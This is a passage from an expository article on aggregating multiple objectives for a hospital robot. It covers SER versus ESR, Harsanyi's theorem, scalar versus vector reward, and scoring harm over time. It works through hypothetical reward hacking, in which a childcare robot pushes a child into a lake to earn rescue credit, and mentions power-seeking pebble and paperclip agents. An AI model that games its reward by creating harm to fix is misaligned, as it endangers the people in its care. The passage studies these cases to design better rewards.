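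Their algorithm also keeps every policy it tries during learning within the constraints, with high probability, if it starts with a strictly safe policy whose costs it knows. Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller as the starting policy for a self-driving car, and a hospital could similarly start with a robot that always stops for people. Without such a policy, the agent breaks the constraints for a while, but the total violation does not keep growing as learning continues. The constraints apply to expected costs, so a collision can still happen even if every policy meets them.

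### Objectives with target levels

Some attributes are best at a middle level. A silent robot startles people, and a loud one wakes patients. If about 50 decibels is right, a designer can score the volume v as −((v − 50)/10)², so that 50 decibels scores 0, 40 and 60 score −1, and 70 scores −4. Squaring penalizes large deviations heavily. The designer can add this score to the others without a new aggregation function, because it already includes the target. Smith and colleagues intended SEBA for such targets as well as for harms whose target is zero.

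Biologists call the maintenance of such levels homeostasis. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that it matters for safety and that alignment researchers have discussed it very little. The idea is better established in models of animal behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats reward as the reduction of an internal deviation and proposes the same approach for autonomous robots. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives the formula

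reward = k × (D before − D after)

where D is the distance from the target and k is a positive constant. Drifting away costs exactly as much as coming back earns, so the agent gains nothing by creating a need in order to satisfy it. Without discounting, the rewards of a run add up to k times the difference between the first and last distances, however long the agent spent off target in between. Discounting gives it a reason to return sooner.

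*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) studies agents with several needs, which must move between resources because each internal level falls while they restore another. Penalizing squared deviations from the targets helps to set priorities, because reducing a larger deviation lowers the total penalty more. If one need is 3 units off target and another is 1 unit off, reducing the first deviation by a unit lowers the penalty by 5, while reducing the second lowers it by 1.

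A single target always leaves some small error, and an agent might put great effort into correcting it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) instead gives each variable a preferred range with soft boundaries, so that small departures count only a little. An agent may also need to consider someone else's level. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), two simulated agents each have an energy level to maintain, and one whose level falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. An agent can learn to infer its partner's level from emotional expressions. Similarly, a robot near people would have to judge from their behaviour whether they are comfortable.

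### Whether the curvature is arbitrary

This arguably replaces one arbitrary number with another. The designers have no basis in the corridor example for choosing between a β of 0.5, which gives Fast, and a β of 5, which gives Moderate. Curvature also depends on units, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but the scores in their grid worlds varied much more widely, which may explain some of its failures.

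The objection is right that a curve needs a justification. But every β above 0.83 makes the sum choose Moderate, which no weights can do without a curve. A hospital that firmly prefers Moderate therefore has a reason to use a curve, even if it cannot say exactly which one.

It can also settle β in the way it settles a weight, by judging two options equally good. Suppose the hospital regards (0.4, 1.0) as exactly as good as (0.6, 0.6). Then

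e^(−0.4β) + e^(−β) = 2e^(−0.6β)

which gives a β of about 2.4. If safety and task also have different weights, the hospital must answer at least one more question. Further answers can show that no single β fits, in which case the exponential is the wrong curve.

When nobody can answer such questions confidently, the agent can choose the action whose worst value across a range of curves is highest. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies to do well under the worst utility function in a set, and tests the method on language-model safety and on exploration. In the corridor, if β could be anything from 0.5 to 5, Fast's worst value in the table is 0.43, Moderate's is 0.60 and Wait's is 0.24, so the robot chooses Moderate. The designers still have to choose the range. With these functions, the worst case is always the largest β in the range, so a designer who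 extends the range upwards to be safe moves the robot towards plain maximin.

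## Averaging over chance before or after aggregating

The same policy can give different returns on different runs, so a designer who has chosen a function f, such as the product, also has to decide whether to average over runs before or after applying it. Scalarised expected return (SER) applies f to the average returns, f(E[R]), while expected scalarised return (ESR) applies f to the returns of each run and then averages the results, E[f(R)].

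For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

f(E[R]) = w₁E[R₁] + w₂E[R₂] = E[w₁R₁ + w₂R₂] = E[f(R)]

For other functions it can decide what the robot does.

### A random mixture in the corridor

Suppose that each pass down the corridor is one run, and that Fast, Moderate and Wait have the same scores on every pass. SER and ESR then agree about all three. They disagree once the robot may choose at random. If it takes Fast with probability p and Wait otherwise, its average safety score is 1 − 0.7p and its average task score is 0.1 + 0.9p. The product of these averages is

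0.1 + 0.83p − 0.63p²

which is highest at a p of about 0.66, where it equals 0.373. Under SER the mixture therefore beats Moderate, which has 0.36. Under ESR the mixture gets 0.30 on the passes where the robot drives fast and 0.10 on those where it waits, which averages 0.23, so Moderate wins easily.

| Function | Fast | Moderate | Wait | Mixture, SER | Mixture, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
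| Product | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.373 | 0.23 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

This mixture loses to Moderate under the minimum. If it is changed slightly so that the robot drives fast on 9 passes out of 16, both its averages are 0.606, so it beats Moderate under SER with the minimum too.

For the product, ESR minus SER equals the covariance of the scores, which measures whether they rise and fall together. In the mixture the covariance is −0.14, because every pass that is good on one objective is bad on the other. SER does not reflect this because it uses only the average scores. Under ESR, randomising between policies never helps, because the value of a mixture is the average of its policies' values and so cannot exceed the best of them.

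### When one bad encounter matters

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give a typical case for each criterion. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so SER suits it. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about how that treatment turns out, so ESR suits them. The same person can need different criteria for different purposes. Rădulescu and colleagues compare a commuter who wants to stay within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75 per cent of the time with one who cannot be late on any day. The monthly targets call for SER and the daily one for ESR.

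A visitor who meets the robot once gains nothing from its safe passes by other people, so ESR is the better criterion if a single bad encounter matters. The result also depends on the utility function. If a robot has a task score of 0.6 and passes people with a safety score of 1.0 half the time and 0.2 the other half, its average scores are the same as Moderate's, so the two tie under SER whatever the function. They also tie under ESR with the product, at 0.36, because the product rises in a straight line with safety when the task score is fixed. Under ESR with the minimum, the robot gets 0.4 and Moderate gets 0.6. With the square root of the product, which ranks outcomes exactly as the product does when no chance is involved, the robot gets 0.56 and Moderate again gets 0.6. To protect people from the bad passes, a designer needs both ESR and a function that flattens as safety rises.

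The designer must also choose what counts as a run. If a run is a whole shift, the robot's returns sum the rewards from all its encounters before the utility function is applied, so a hundred uneventful encounters can mask a bad one. Treating each encounter as a run avoids this. Mertens and colleagues also describe a third criterion, which applies the function to the rewards at each time step.

### Harsanyi's theorem

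Both criteria have a cost when the function is non-linear, and a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows what it is. Harsanyi wanted to combine the preferences of several people into one overall preference. He assumed that:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The overall preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the overall preferences are also indifferent between them. This is called Pareto indifference.

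It follows that the overall utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

U = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The proof is short. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must have the same overall value. The overall value is therefore some function g of the list of individual expected utilities. Now toss a coin that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. Each person's expected utility is then p times its value under L plus 1 − p times its value under M. By the second premise, the overall value is averaged in the same way. If v and w are the lists of expected utilities for L and M, this means

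g(pv + (1 − p)w) = p·g(v) + (1 − p)·g(w)

A function that always turns averages into averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The premises do not determine the signs of the weights. Pitis chooses Pareto indifference partly because it allows the overall preference to go against a sociopath's when everyone else is indifferent. Positive weights require the stronger condition that the overall preference rises with each person's.

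Now suppose that the scores in the corridor are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. SER with the product satisfies the third premise, since it depends only on expected scores, but it violates the second. It gives Fast 0.30 and Wait 0.10, so by the independence axiom Fast for certain should be at least as good as any mixture of the two, yet it gives the mixture 0.373. ESR maximises the expected value of f, so it satisfies the second premise but violates the third. With the product, it ranks a 10 per cent chance of (1, 1), and otherwise (0, 0), above an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), because the expected products are 0.1 and 0. However, the average scores on both objectives are 0.1 for the first lottery and 0.5 for the second.

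If the two scores were the utilities of two people, both would object to that choice. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about combining people's preferences in an AI system, uses this as its main argument for adding utilities. An AI that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but does not maximise a weighted sum can make choices that everybody thinks are worse. The post argues against an extra term for equality on the same grounds, because people's utility functions already reflect their dislike of risk and the term could only lead the AI to overrule them all.

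### Diamond's objection from fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the second premise rules out concern for fairness. Suppose the robot carries one dose of a medicine that two patients need equally. Giving it to the first patient yields utilities (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). With equal weights the two options are equally good, and independence then implies that a coin toss between them is no better than either. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

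SER with the product also ranks the toss above the two certain options. The toss has average utilities of (0.5, 0.5) and so a value of 0.25, while each certain option has a value of 0. ESR with any symmetric function gives all three the same value, because one patient goes without in every case.

A comment on the Harsanyi post gives a version that does not appeal to fairness as a value. One agent wants to turn most of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn most of it into staples. If they fought, each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. Choosing either outcome for certain would leave one agent with no chance. An AI that must leave each agent no worse off than fighting would therefore has to prefer an even lottery between the two outcomes to either one for certain, and no utility function has this preference.

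One reply to Diamond is to describe the outcomes more fully. "The first patient gets the dose after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets it because the robot always favours her" then count as different outcomes, and the first can have a higher utility. The axiom still holds, but the robot's utility function must depend on how it made the decision as well as on what happened.

Another reply is that a preference for the toss is hard to act on. Once the first patient has won the toss, the robot faces an option that it ranked below tossing, so it should toss again. Likewise, in the corridor, the robot has a value of 0.10 after drawing Wait and 0.30 after drawing Fast, but drawing again is worth 0.373 in both cases. If it re-evaluated its options after each draw, it would never set off. It has to choose its policy once, at the start, and stick to the result of the draw.

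Commenters on the post suggest avoiding this by tossing the coin first and then building an AI that serves the winner. That AI satisfies all the axioms, but the objection raised there is that it does not have the people's joint preferences, because they had to choose the lottery themselves. This may be good enough for a hospital, where the staff can decide by lot which patient comes first and the robot only needs to follow the list.

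### From persons to objectives

Pitis applies the theorem both to several people and to "a single individual's competing interests". The premises do not carry over equally well.

Diamond's objection is much weaker when the utilities being combined represent objectives rather than people, because a robot that always favours safety over speed doesn't deny anyone a fair chance. The objection applies again if different objectives represent different people, for example when one safety score is for patients and another is for visitors.

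Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails when people's probabilities differ. He suggests using the agent's probabilities for everybody, which overrides some people's beliefs. The premise of shared beliefs is easier to accept for a robot that evaluates all its objectives with one model of the corridor, because every objective then uses the same probabilities.

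The best argument for Pareto indifference, however, is that if no person prefers either of two lotteries, nobody can complain about the choice. This argument does not apply to objectives, which cannot complain, and a hospital may care how often two of its objectives fail together, as in the example of the overloaded nurse. For objectives, the third premise includes additive independence, so a hospital that rejects additive independence has no reason to accept the premise.

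When Harsanyi's theorem is applied to objectives, even its first premise assumes utility independence, because the hospital has "preferences about safety alone" only if it judges gambles on safety in the same way at every task level. A person, by contrast, has preferences whatever happens to other people. For objectives, then, the theorem gives the consequences of independence conditions that the designers must check with the hospital. It supports adding up the interests of the people in the corridor more strongly than it supports adding safety to speed.

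### What a single reward can reproduce

For a learning agent, the corresponding question is whether one reward can replace several. Skalse and Abate study this question for Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several such rewards, so their setting is SER. They prove that if a single Markovian reward gives the same ranking of all policies, with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

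The proof resembles Harsanyi's. Each policy gives an expected count of how often the robot takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. The expected return on any Markovian reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the counts. If a single reward reproduces the ranking, two policies with the same expected return on every original objective must tie, so they also have the same expected return on the single reward. That return therefore depends on the counts only through the original returns. Since all of these returns are linear in the counts, the return on the single reward must be a weighted sum of the original ones, plus a constant.

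Skalse and Abate point out that this does not follow directly from Harsanyi's theorem. His version assumes finitely many outcomes and preferences over all lotteries on them. A robot may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those runs.

The theorem excludes every rule whose ranking cannot be reproduced by a weighted sum. Skalse and Abate work out four cases, which the table shows for two objectives.

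| Rule | Why no weighted sum fits | Degenerate cases in which one does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for safety | The task must have some weight to break ties, and task gains then outweigh a small enough loss of safety | One objective never varies between policies, or the two rank all policies in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Maximin | Only the lower return counts, so the exchange rate changes when the other return becomes the lower one | The same objective has the lower return under every policy |
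| Counting how many objectives reach their thresholds | The count jumps at a threshold, while a sum changes gradually | No threshold separates any two policies |
| Raising safety to a threshold, then maximising the task | Only safety counts below the threshold and only the task above it | All policies reach the threshold, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank all policies alike |

Maximin involves hardly any trade-off in the degenerate cases. For example, if task returns are always higher than safety returns, it maximises safety alone.

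The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, and a single reward can do much more if the designer cares only about the best one. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is the best policy for some Markovian reward. This reward gives 0 for the action the policy takes in each state and −1 for any other. In the corridor, a reward of 0 for slowing down and steering around people, and −1 for anything else, makes Moderate the best choice. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the robot should do in every state. Learning agents also rarely find the best policy in complex environments, which is why Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking. A reward that ranks only the best policy correctly may lead the agent to choose badly among the policies it can find.

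Even then, a single Markovian reward cannot express some tasks. If two policies are both best for such a reward, so is any policy that mixes their actions. The reward therefore cannot express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both best, so is switching between them. It also cannot make random behaviour the only best choice, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. Several rewards together can express more. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, describes a task as a set of acceptable policies and proves that a multidimensional Markovian reward can specify every such set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate ones.

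The theorem also assumes that the states stay fixed. This assumption matters under ESR, where the designer applies a curve to the return of each run. Skalse and Abate also prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only in unit and zero point. No Markovian reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm or exponential of another reward's return. The result does not apply to the method of rewarding each step by the change in f of the running total, because that method adds the total to the state.

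A single reward cannot reproduce the ranking given by SER with a non-linear function, even if the reward depends on the whole past. The expected return of a mixture is the average of the expected returns of its parts, so it can never be higher than all of them. SER with the product, however, ranks the mixture of Fast and Wait above both.

### The dispute over scalar reward

These results bear on a dispute about whether a scalar reward (a single number at each step) is enough for an intelligent agent. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised case, because a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*,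 one of them, Richard Sutton, had gone further in a 2015 conversation, saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that linear weights miss some good compromises and that no scalar reproduces a lexicographic order. They also argued that the scalar case is the special one, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. Methods for vectors therefore cover scalar problems too, but methods for scalars don't cover all vector problems.

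Each side is partly right about what a reward can express. Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar can represent weighted combinations. Skalse and Abate's theorem adds that, among complete rankings of policies by expected returns, a Markovian scalar can represent only those given by weighted combinations. The claim about attitudes to risk fails for Markovian rewards on the original states, but Silver and colleagues let the environment, which emits the reward, depend on the whole history. Such a scalar reward can represent any ESR objective. Vamplew and colleagues are right about lexicographic order as a complete ranking, although with finitely many options a large enough weight can still select the same best one.

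Their argument about generality is correct but proves less than it seems to. A vector of rewards doesn't rank policies until somebody adds an aggregation rule, and if the resulting preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a single utility can represent them. For Markovian rewards, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that, under four assumptions about what Sutton's hypothesis means, it holds if and only if preferences satisfy five axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and one about time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must rule out goals that cannot be compared or traded off against each other. Whether a scalar can express a hospital's goals therefore depends on whether the hospital accepts these axioms, and a hospital that insists on strict priority for safety does not.

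These points do not settle whether reward maximisation produces intelligence, which Silver and colleagues separate from the claim that rewards can express every goal. A robot could become highly capable while maximising a plain weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues offer evidence from biology, such as the finding that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry. This shows that the trade-off between needs changes with circumstances, but it is compatible with a scalar reward, because such a reward can depend on the animal's state, including hunger.

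Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. The comparison is fair, but the danger comes from what the reward leaves out. A weighted sum that included harm to people would give the agent a reason to avoid harming them, and a vector of rewards that omitted harm would be as dangerous as the pebble reward.

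Vamplew and colleagues make a better case on practical grounds. An agent that learns about each objective separately can change its behaviour almost at once when people change the trade-off, whereas an agent that has only observed the total has to learn again. The first agent can also detect a trade-off that nobody has considered. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage and lost production, so it asks a person or, if nobody answers, shuts down safely. If there is no time even for that, it acts and reports the decision for review. As Skalse and Abate observe, these arguments are qualitative. They support keeping the scores separate while the robot learns and recording them afterwards, and a hospital can do both even if its robot chooses by a weighted sum.

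## Aggregating over time: repeated harm and responsibility

SER and ESR both start by adding up each objective's rewards over a run. This lets a good deed make up for an earlier harm, just as a weighted sum lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. This is a problem when a robot can create the opportunity for a good deed by first doing harm.

### Sums, averages and worst moments

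Suppose a robot passes a patient ten times a day. On one day, it frightens her once, with a safety reward of −5, and the other nine passes have a reward of 0. On another, every pass annoys her slightly, at −1. The day with one fright has the better sum (−5 against −10) but the worse minimum (−5 against −1). *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) shows that a sum, a mean and a maximum can lead to different policies even in a toy environment. Many such functions need little memory, because an agent can update them one reward at a time. It needs to store only the lowest reward so far for a minimum, and the total and number of rewards for a mean.

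*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests judging a plan by its worst moment when the planner wants to limit the highest cost at any time, and by the product of its scores over time when scores from different moments can't be compared. The product still needs a meaningful zero, as it does when combining objectives.

One hospital may need several of these functions at once. A patient may mind a single very close pass, a nurse may mind the twentieth interruption of a shift, and management may care about the yearly number of injuries. Mertens and colleagues argue that SER and ESR each handle non-linear effects on one timescale, and that neither can handle a problem with non-linear effects on several timescales.

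### The robot that pushes a child into a lake

*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a hypothetical childcare robot beside a lake. The robot assigns a high utility to saving a child's life, a very low utility to a drowned child, a slightly negative utility to a wet child, and 0 to leaving the child alone. If the robot is confident it can rescue the child, it therefore gains utility by pushing the child into the lake and pulling them out.

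In their formal version, a world is a set of true statements, and every statement outside the set counts as false. An action has prerequisites, which must hold beforehand, and consequences, which hold afterwards. The same action may lead to different worlds, to allow for outside influences. The example has three statements: John has rescued the baby, the baby is in the water, and John is at home. John, who stands in for the robot, can push the baby in, rescue it or go home. The world "rescued" has a utility of 0.5 and the world "water" has −0.2. "Home" has 0.5 if John has rescued the baby and −0.3 if he has left it in the water.

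A sequence is a list of worlds in which some action leads from each world to the next. If John adds up the utilities, every push followed by a rescue gains him −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and he can repeat the cycle forever. Yun and colleagues therefore look for a function that scores a whole sequence from −1 to 1 and removes the incentive to repeat the cycle. This function aggregates across moments rather than across objectives.

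The incentive depends partly on how the designers score a child who is safe and dry. In the story this is worth 0, and in the formal example John has no option to wait. If he could stay in the "rescued" world and collect 0.5 at every step, he would get 1.0 for two steps of waiting but only 0.3 for a push and a rescue. Designers can therefore avoid the problem by rewarding the child's condition instead of the rescue. The homeostatic reward formula, which penalizes the agent for drifting off target, also avoids it. But designers often reward events such as rescues and deliveries because these are what they want the robot to achieve, and then the problem remains.

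### Nine properties of a score for sequences

Yun and colleagues list nine properties that such a function might have:

1. Non-recovery: adding events never raises the score.
2. Loss conservation: if adding a stretch of events does not raise the score, that stretch scores zero or less by itself.
3. Redundancy: going through the same stretch again changes the score by less than it did before.
4. Independence: worlds outside the sequence do not affect its score.
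5. Decreasing benefits: if two events in a row raise the score, the later one raises it by less.
6. Increasing losses: if two events in a row lower the score, the later one lowers it by more.
7. Zero initialisation: a sequence of one world scores 0.
8. Value initialisation: a sequence of one world scores that world's utility.
9. Weak additivity: adding a world with positive utility never lowers the score, and adding one with negative utility never raises it.

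No function has all nine properties, because zero initialisation and value initialisation give different scores to any single world whose utility is not 0, and each must hold for every utility function. A designer has to choose between them. Zero initialisation suits a robot that arrives to find a child already in the water, since the robot did not cause that situation.

The formula for increasing losses does not match its description. According to the description, the later loss should be larger, but the inequality requires the later change to be greater than the earlier one. Both changes are negative, so this makes the later loss smaller. For example, falls of 0.3 and then 0.1 satisfy the inequality, because −0.1 is greater than −0.3.

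Increasing losses, as stated in words, conflicts with redundancy. If the same bad world can occur twice in a row and lowers the score each time, redundancy requires the repeat to count for less, while increasing losses requires it to count for more. Redundancy makes sense for rewards because it stops a robot from collecting full credit for repeated rescues. It is much harder to defend for harms, because a child who goes into the lake a second time is harmed no less than the first time and is probably more frightened.

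### Mean, blame and occurrence-discounted blame

Yun and colleagues then test three functions. For a sequence of worlds with utilities u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, these are

mean = (u₀ + u₁ + … + uₙ) / (n + 1)

blame = (min(0, u₁) + … + min(0, uₙ)) / k

occurrence-discounted blame = (min(0, u₁)/v₁ + … + min(0, uₙ)/vₙ) / k

Here k is the number of bad worlds in the sequence, and both blame functions are 0 if there are none. The term vᵢ is the number of times the i-th world has occurred so far, so a second visit to a bad world counts half as much as the first, and a third visit counts a third as much. Both functions ignore positive utilities and leave out the first world, which was already in place when the robot found it.

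The paper defines k using a set of worlds, which suggests counting each bad world once. But its published scores can be reproduced only if k counts every visit, including one at the start. For the sequence water → rescued → water, the later visit contributes −0.2 and k is 2, so blame is −0.1. Occurrence discounting halves the contribution, which reduces the blame to −0.05.

| Sequence | Mean | Blame | Occurrence-discounted blame |
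|---|---|---|---|
| water | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| water → home | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| water → rescued | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| water → rescued → home | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| water → rescued → water | 0.03 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| water → rescued → water → home | −0.05 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| water → rescued → water → rescued | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| water → rescued → water → rescued → water | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

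Yun and colleagues want a single rescue to score higher than a rescue followed by a push and another rescue. The mean is 0.15 in each case, but both blame functions rank the single rescue higher, so they seem to solve the problem.

### What happens when the baby starts out safe

All the published sequences start with the baby in the water. The results differ if John starts in the "rescued" world and then pushes the baby in and rescues it several times. The last column sums the negative utilities without dividing by k.

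| Pushes, each followed by a rescue | Sum | Mean | Blame | Occurrence-discounted blame | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.27 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.22 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −2.0 |

Both blame functions discourage the first push. After that, blame stays at −0.20 however often John repeats the cycle, and occurrence-discounted blame improves with every further push. The functions also give the same score whether John pushed the baby or it slipped. If the baby falls in by accident and John rescues it, his occurrence-discounted score is −0.20. He can raise it to −0.15 by pushing the baby back in and rescuing it again, so the function can encourage the cycle it was meant to stop.

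The cause is the division by k, which turns a total into an average over bad worlds, so a mild harm after a severe one raises the average. Suppose the sequence starts in a harmless world and a harm of −1 follows, so that blame is −1. If a further harm of −0.01 occurs, blame becomes (−1 − 0.01)/2 = −0.505. This can happen in John's set of worlds if "water" has a utility of −1 and "home" after it has −0.01. Since non-recovery must hold for every utility function, neither blame function satisfies it, contrary to the paper's claim that both do.

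Three more published verdicts are wrong. The table gives the paper's verdicts on eight of the properties and marks those that the formulas contradict.

| Property | Mean | Blame | Occurrence-discounted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | No | Yes (should be no) | Yes (should be no) |
| Loss conservation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundancy | No | No | Yes (should be no) |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
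| Decreasing benefits | No | Yes (should be no) | Yes (should be no) |
| Increasing losses | No | No | No |
| Zero initialisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value initialisation | Yes | No | No |

Blame violates decreasing benefits, which would hold automatically if the score never rose. Three different harms of −1, −0.9 and −0.01 give blame scores of −1, −0.95 and −0.64 in turn, so the second rise is larger than the first. All three functions fail redundancy because its inequality is strict. Repeating a harmless stretch changes both blame scores by 0 each time, and 0 is not greater than 0. If the definition allowed ties, the mean and blame would satisfy it, but occurrence-discounted blame still would not. This score stays at −0.5 when a different harm of −0.5 follows a harm of −0.5, but rises to −0.42 when the later harm is repeated.

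Weak additivity also fails for all three. The mean falls when a world worth 0.1 follows one worth 0.5, and both blame functions rise when a small harm follows a large one. The verdicts on increasing losses are right under every version of that property.

Leaving out the division by k fixes much of this. The total harm score never rises, so it satisfies non-recovery and weak additivity, and every push by John lowers it by another 0.2. If the score has to stay above −1, a designer can replace the total T with eᵀ − 1, which keeps the order of the sequences. Total harm also gives John a reason to act after an accident. If he stood and watched the baby in the water, his blame score would stay at −0.20, the same as if he rescued the baby, but his total would fall by 0.2 with every step.

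Yun and colleagues call the ideas in their peer-reviewed conference paper preliminary. They conclude that responsibility is hard to capture with utilities attached to states. The errors in the table do not undermine this conclusion, because even total harm is the same for a push and a slip.

### Blame for a choice

To distinguish a push from a slip, a score must depend on what the robot did and what would have happened otherwise. Yun and colleagues name blameworthiness, causality and intention as the missing ideas, and leave uncertainty to later work. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines blameworthiness with a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on others and so predicts the effects of actions that nobody took. The agent may be unsure which model is right, so it assigns probabilities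 to several.

For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome, let

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

This is the amount by which a makes the outcome more likely than a′ does. The degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

where c is the cost of an action to the agent and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The overall degree is the highest value over all alternatives. If the alternative costs no more than the action, blame is simply δ. A costlier alternative reduces it, because we do not usually blame people for failing to give up their own lives to save someone. A large N makes cost matter less, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice is somewhat subjective.

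Suppose the childcare robot can push the child, sit nearby, or stand between the child and the lake, and the child then ends up in the water with probability 1, 0.05 or 0.01, respectively. If all three actions cost the same, the degrees of blame are 0.99 for pushing, 0.04 for sitting and 0 for standing guard. If guarding costs 5 more than the other actions and N is 10, the degree for sitting falls to 0.02, but the degree for pushing falls only to 0.95, because sitting costs no more than pushing and would almost certainly have kept the child dry. A later rescue doesn't change these figures, since they concern the choice that put the child in danger.

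Because the definition uses only beliefs held before the action, a robot can calculate the degrees in advance. These beliefs can be the ones a careful agent would have held, rather than the robot's own. For example, if a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings and sincerely expects no side effects, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities that a careful reader would have assigned. Similarly, poor training data would not excuse a robot that underestimates the danger of slippery stones if its makers could easily have learned about it.

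Intention requires a separate test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had that outcome been certain anyway. A robot that pushes a child into the water to rescue it would have no reason to push if the child were going to end up there anyway, so it intends the child to be in the water as a means to the rescue. A robot that swerves to avoid a cyclist and knocks a child into the water would have swerved even if the child's fall had been certain, so it does not intend the fall. Both robots can still be blameworthy, since the degree of blame does not depend on intention.

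The lake problem can return if designers also give credit for good deeds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise for an intended outcome against a default action, such as doing nothing. Once the child is in the water, rescuing it is far better than doing nothing, so a robot that receives enough praise for the rescue could again gain by pushing the child in. Their framework also allows an action to be a whole plan. Suppose the child stays safe with probability 0.999 if left alone and 0.95 if pushed and then rescued. The plan then makes the child less safe than the default, so there is no improvement to praise. Designers therefore need to judge the plan as a whole.

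Judging whole plans creates a different problem for repeated harm. If the outcome is "the child goes into the lake at least once", a plan with ten pushes is no more blameworthy than a plan with one, because a single push already makes the outcome certain. The designers must treat each time the child goes in as a separate outcome and decide how to combine the degrees of blame. Adding them makes ten pushes about ten times as bad as one, while averaging them would reproduce the fault in Yun and colleagues' functions. Blameworthiness therefore gives a better score for each harm, but the designers still need an aggregation function to combine the scores.

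A fleet of robots can cause harm for which no single robot has much blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish, each correctly expecting the others to do so whatever he does. None of them could have saved the stock alone, so each has very little blame. Similarly, two delivery robots that block a patient's doorway could each have zero blameworthiness if either one is enough to block it and each is certain that the other will. If the fleet is treated as a single agent, it is to blame, since the robots together could have kept the doorway clear. How to divide that blame among the individuals remains an open question.

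### Objectives with different discount rates

Aggregating over time also causes problems when nothing harmful happens, if the objectives discount the future at different rates. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses either work or play each day and adds their discounted values. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

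| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays and postpones the work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

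The reversal happens because the value of playing tomorrow instead of working changes between today and tomorrow. Seen from today, playing gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of work, so it is a mistake. Seen from tomorrow, it gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so it is worthwhile. A hospital robot could follow the same pattern, with speed in place of play and the slow growth of patients' trust in place of work. Each day it would drive fast and plan to drive gently from the next day on.

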